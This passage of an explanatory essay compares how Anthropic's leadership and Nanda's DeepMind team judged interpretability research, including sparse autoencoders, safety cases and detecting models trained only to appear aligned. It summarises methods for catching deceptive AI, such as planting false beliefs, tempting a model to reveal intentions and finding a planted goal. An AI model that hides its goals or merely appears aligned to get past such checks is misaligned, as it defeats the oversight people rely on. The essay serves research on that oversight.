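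At a company with 5,000 employees, an increase of one percentage point would add 50 people, about as many as the survey estimates work on pragmatic interpretability in total. That could matter more than how the company divided its existing interpretability researchers between the two approaches.

The survey also includes Ryan Greenblatt's argument that, if timelines are short, companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases, which are rigorous arguments that a system is safe. If he is right, a leader who expects powerful AI soon may not require the kind of proof that ambitious interpretability is supposed to make possible.

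### Why DeepMind and Anthropic chose differently

Both Amodei and Nanda's team took seriously the possibility of powerful AI within a few years, so different forecasts can't explain much of their disagreement. They differed more over what interpretability had achieved. In April 2025, Amodei felt that the field was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". As one example, he described how researchers had amplified the SAE concept for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude until the model kept bringing up the bridge. This showed that the concept was real and researchers could use it to change the model's behaviour.

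Nanda's team at DeepMind wanted to know whether SAEs did a job better than simpler methods, and often they didn't. The two reactions are compatible, because a tool can reveal things that nobody could see before and still be a poor choice for most practical tasks. Amodei was mainly judging how far the field had come, while the DeepMind team was deciding what to work on next.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind researchers also suggest why progress might stall. Their theory is that a network has some legible structure, which shows the main factors behind its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect how well it performs. They think interpretability's successes come from the legible structure and that researchers have made little progress on the rest. They are content to ignore the messy part or limit its influence, but someone who wants to detect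 most of a model's problems can't ignore it so easily, because some of the problems might be there.

A deeper difference is whether interpretability provides evidence that no other method can. Amodei wants it to act as an independent check on models that training might have taught only to appear aligned. If it is the only such check, developers have a strong reason to pursue it even if they are unlikely to finish in time.

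Nanda's team used to think looking inside a model was inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour, but no longer does. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* describes several other ways to look for deception, including training a model to be more forthcoming, planting false beliefs to trick it and setting up situations that tempt it to reveal its intentions. If these methods can catch some of what interpretability misses, failing to reverse-engineer a network is less serious.

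This difference probably explains more of the disagreement than any other. In the worked example, it changes how valuable full understanding is but doesn't affect when dangerous AI arrives. So two people with the same forecast would reach different conclusions if one thought developers had no good substitute for understanding and the other thought they had several imperfect ones.

Their positions may also have influenced them. As a chief executive, Amodei could direct money towards interpretability and lobby governments for more time, whereas Nanda's team was choosing its own projects. Amodei acknowledged that what he had seen at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic coloured his view of the field's history. Anthropic had made interpretability central from the start and hoped to profit from it. Nanda and colleagues deny changing course to prove themselves useful to Google, and say they have a lot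 of autonomy. They point out that people outside AI companies had argued for a similar approach.

The two companies are also closer than their public statements suggest. Amodei began his essay by describing a tool that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, but his goal for 2027 was to detect problems. When he asked other companies to invest more in interpretability, he didn't ask them to reverse-engineer whole networks. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists both him and Nanda under pragmatic interpretability, along with Anthropic's experiment on finding a planted goal. By October 2026, Anthropic was using interpretability as one part of a wider assessment that included behavioural tests, roughly the role Nanda had recommended.
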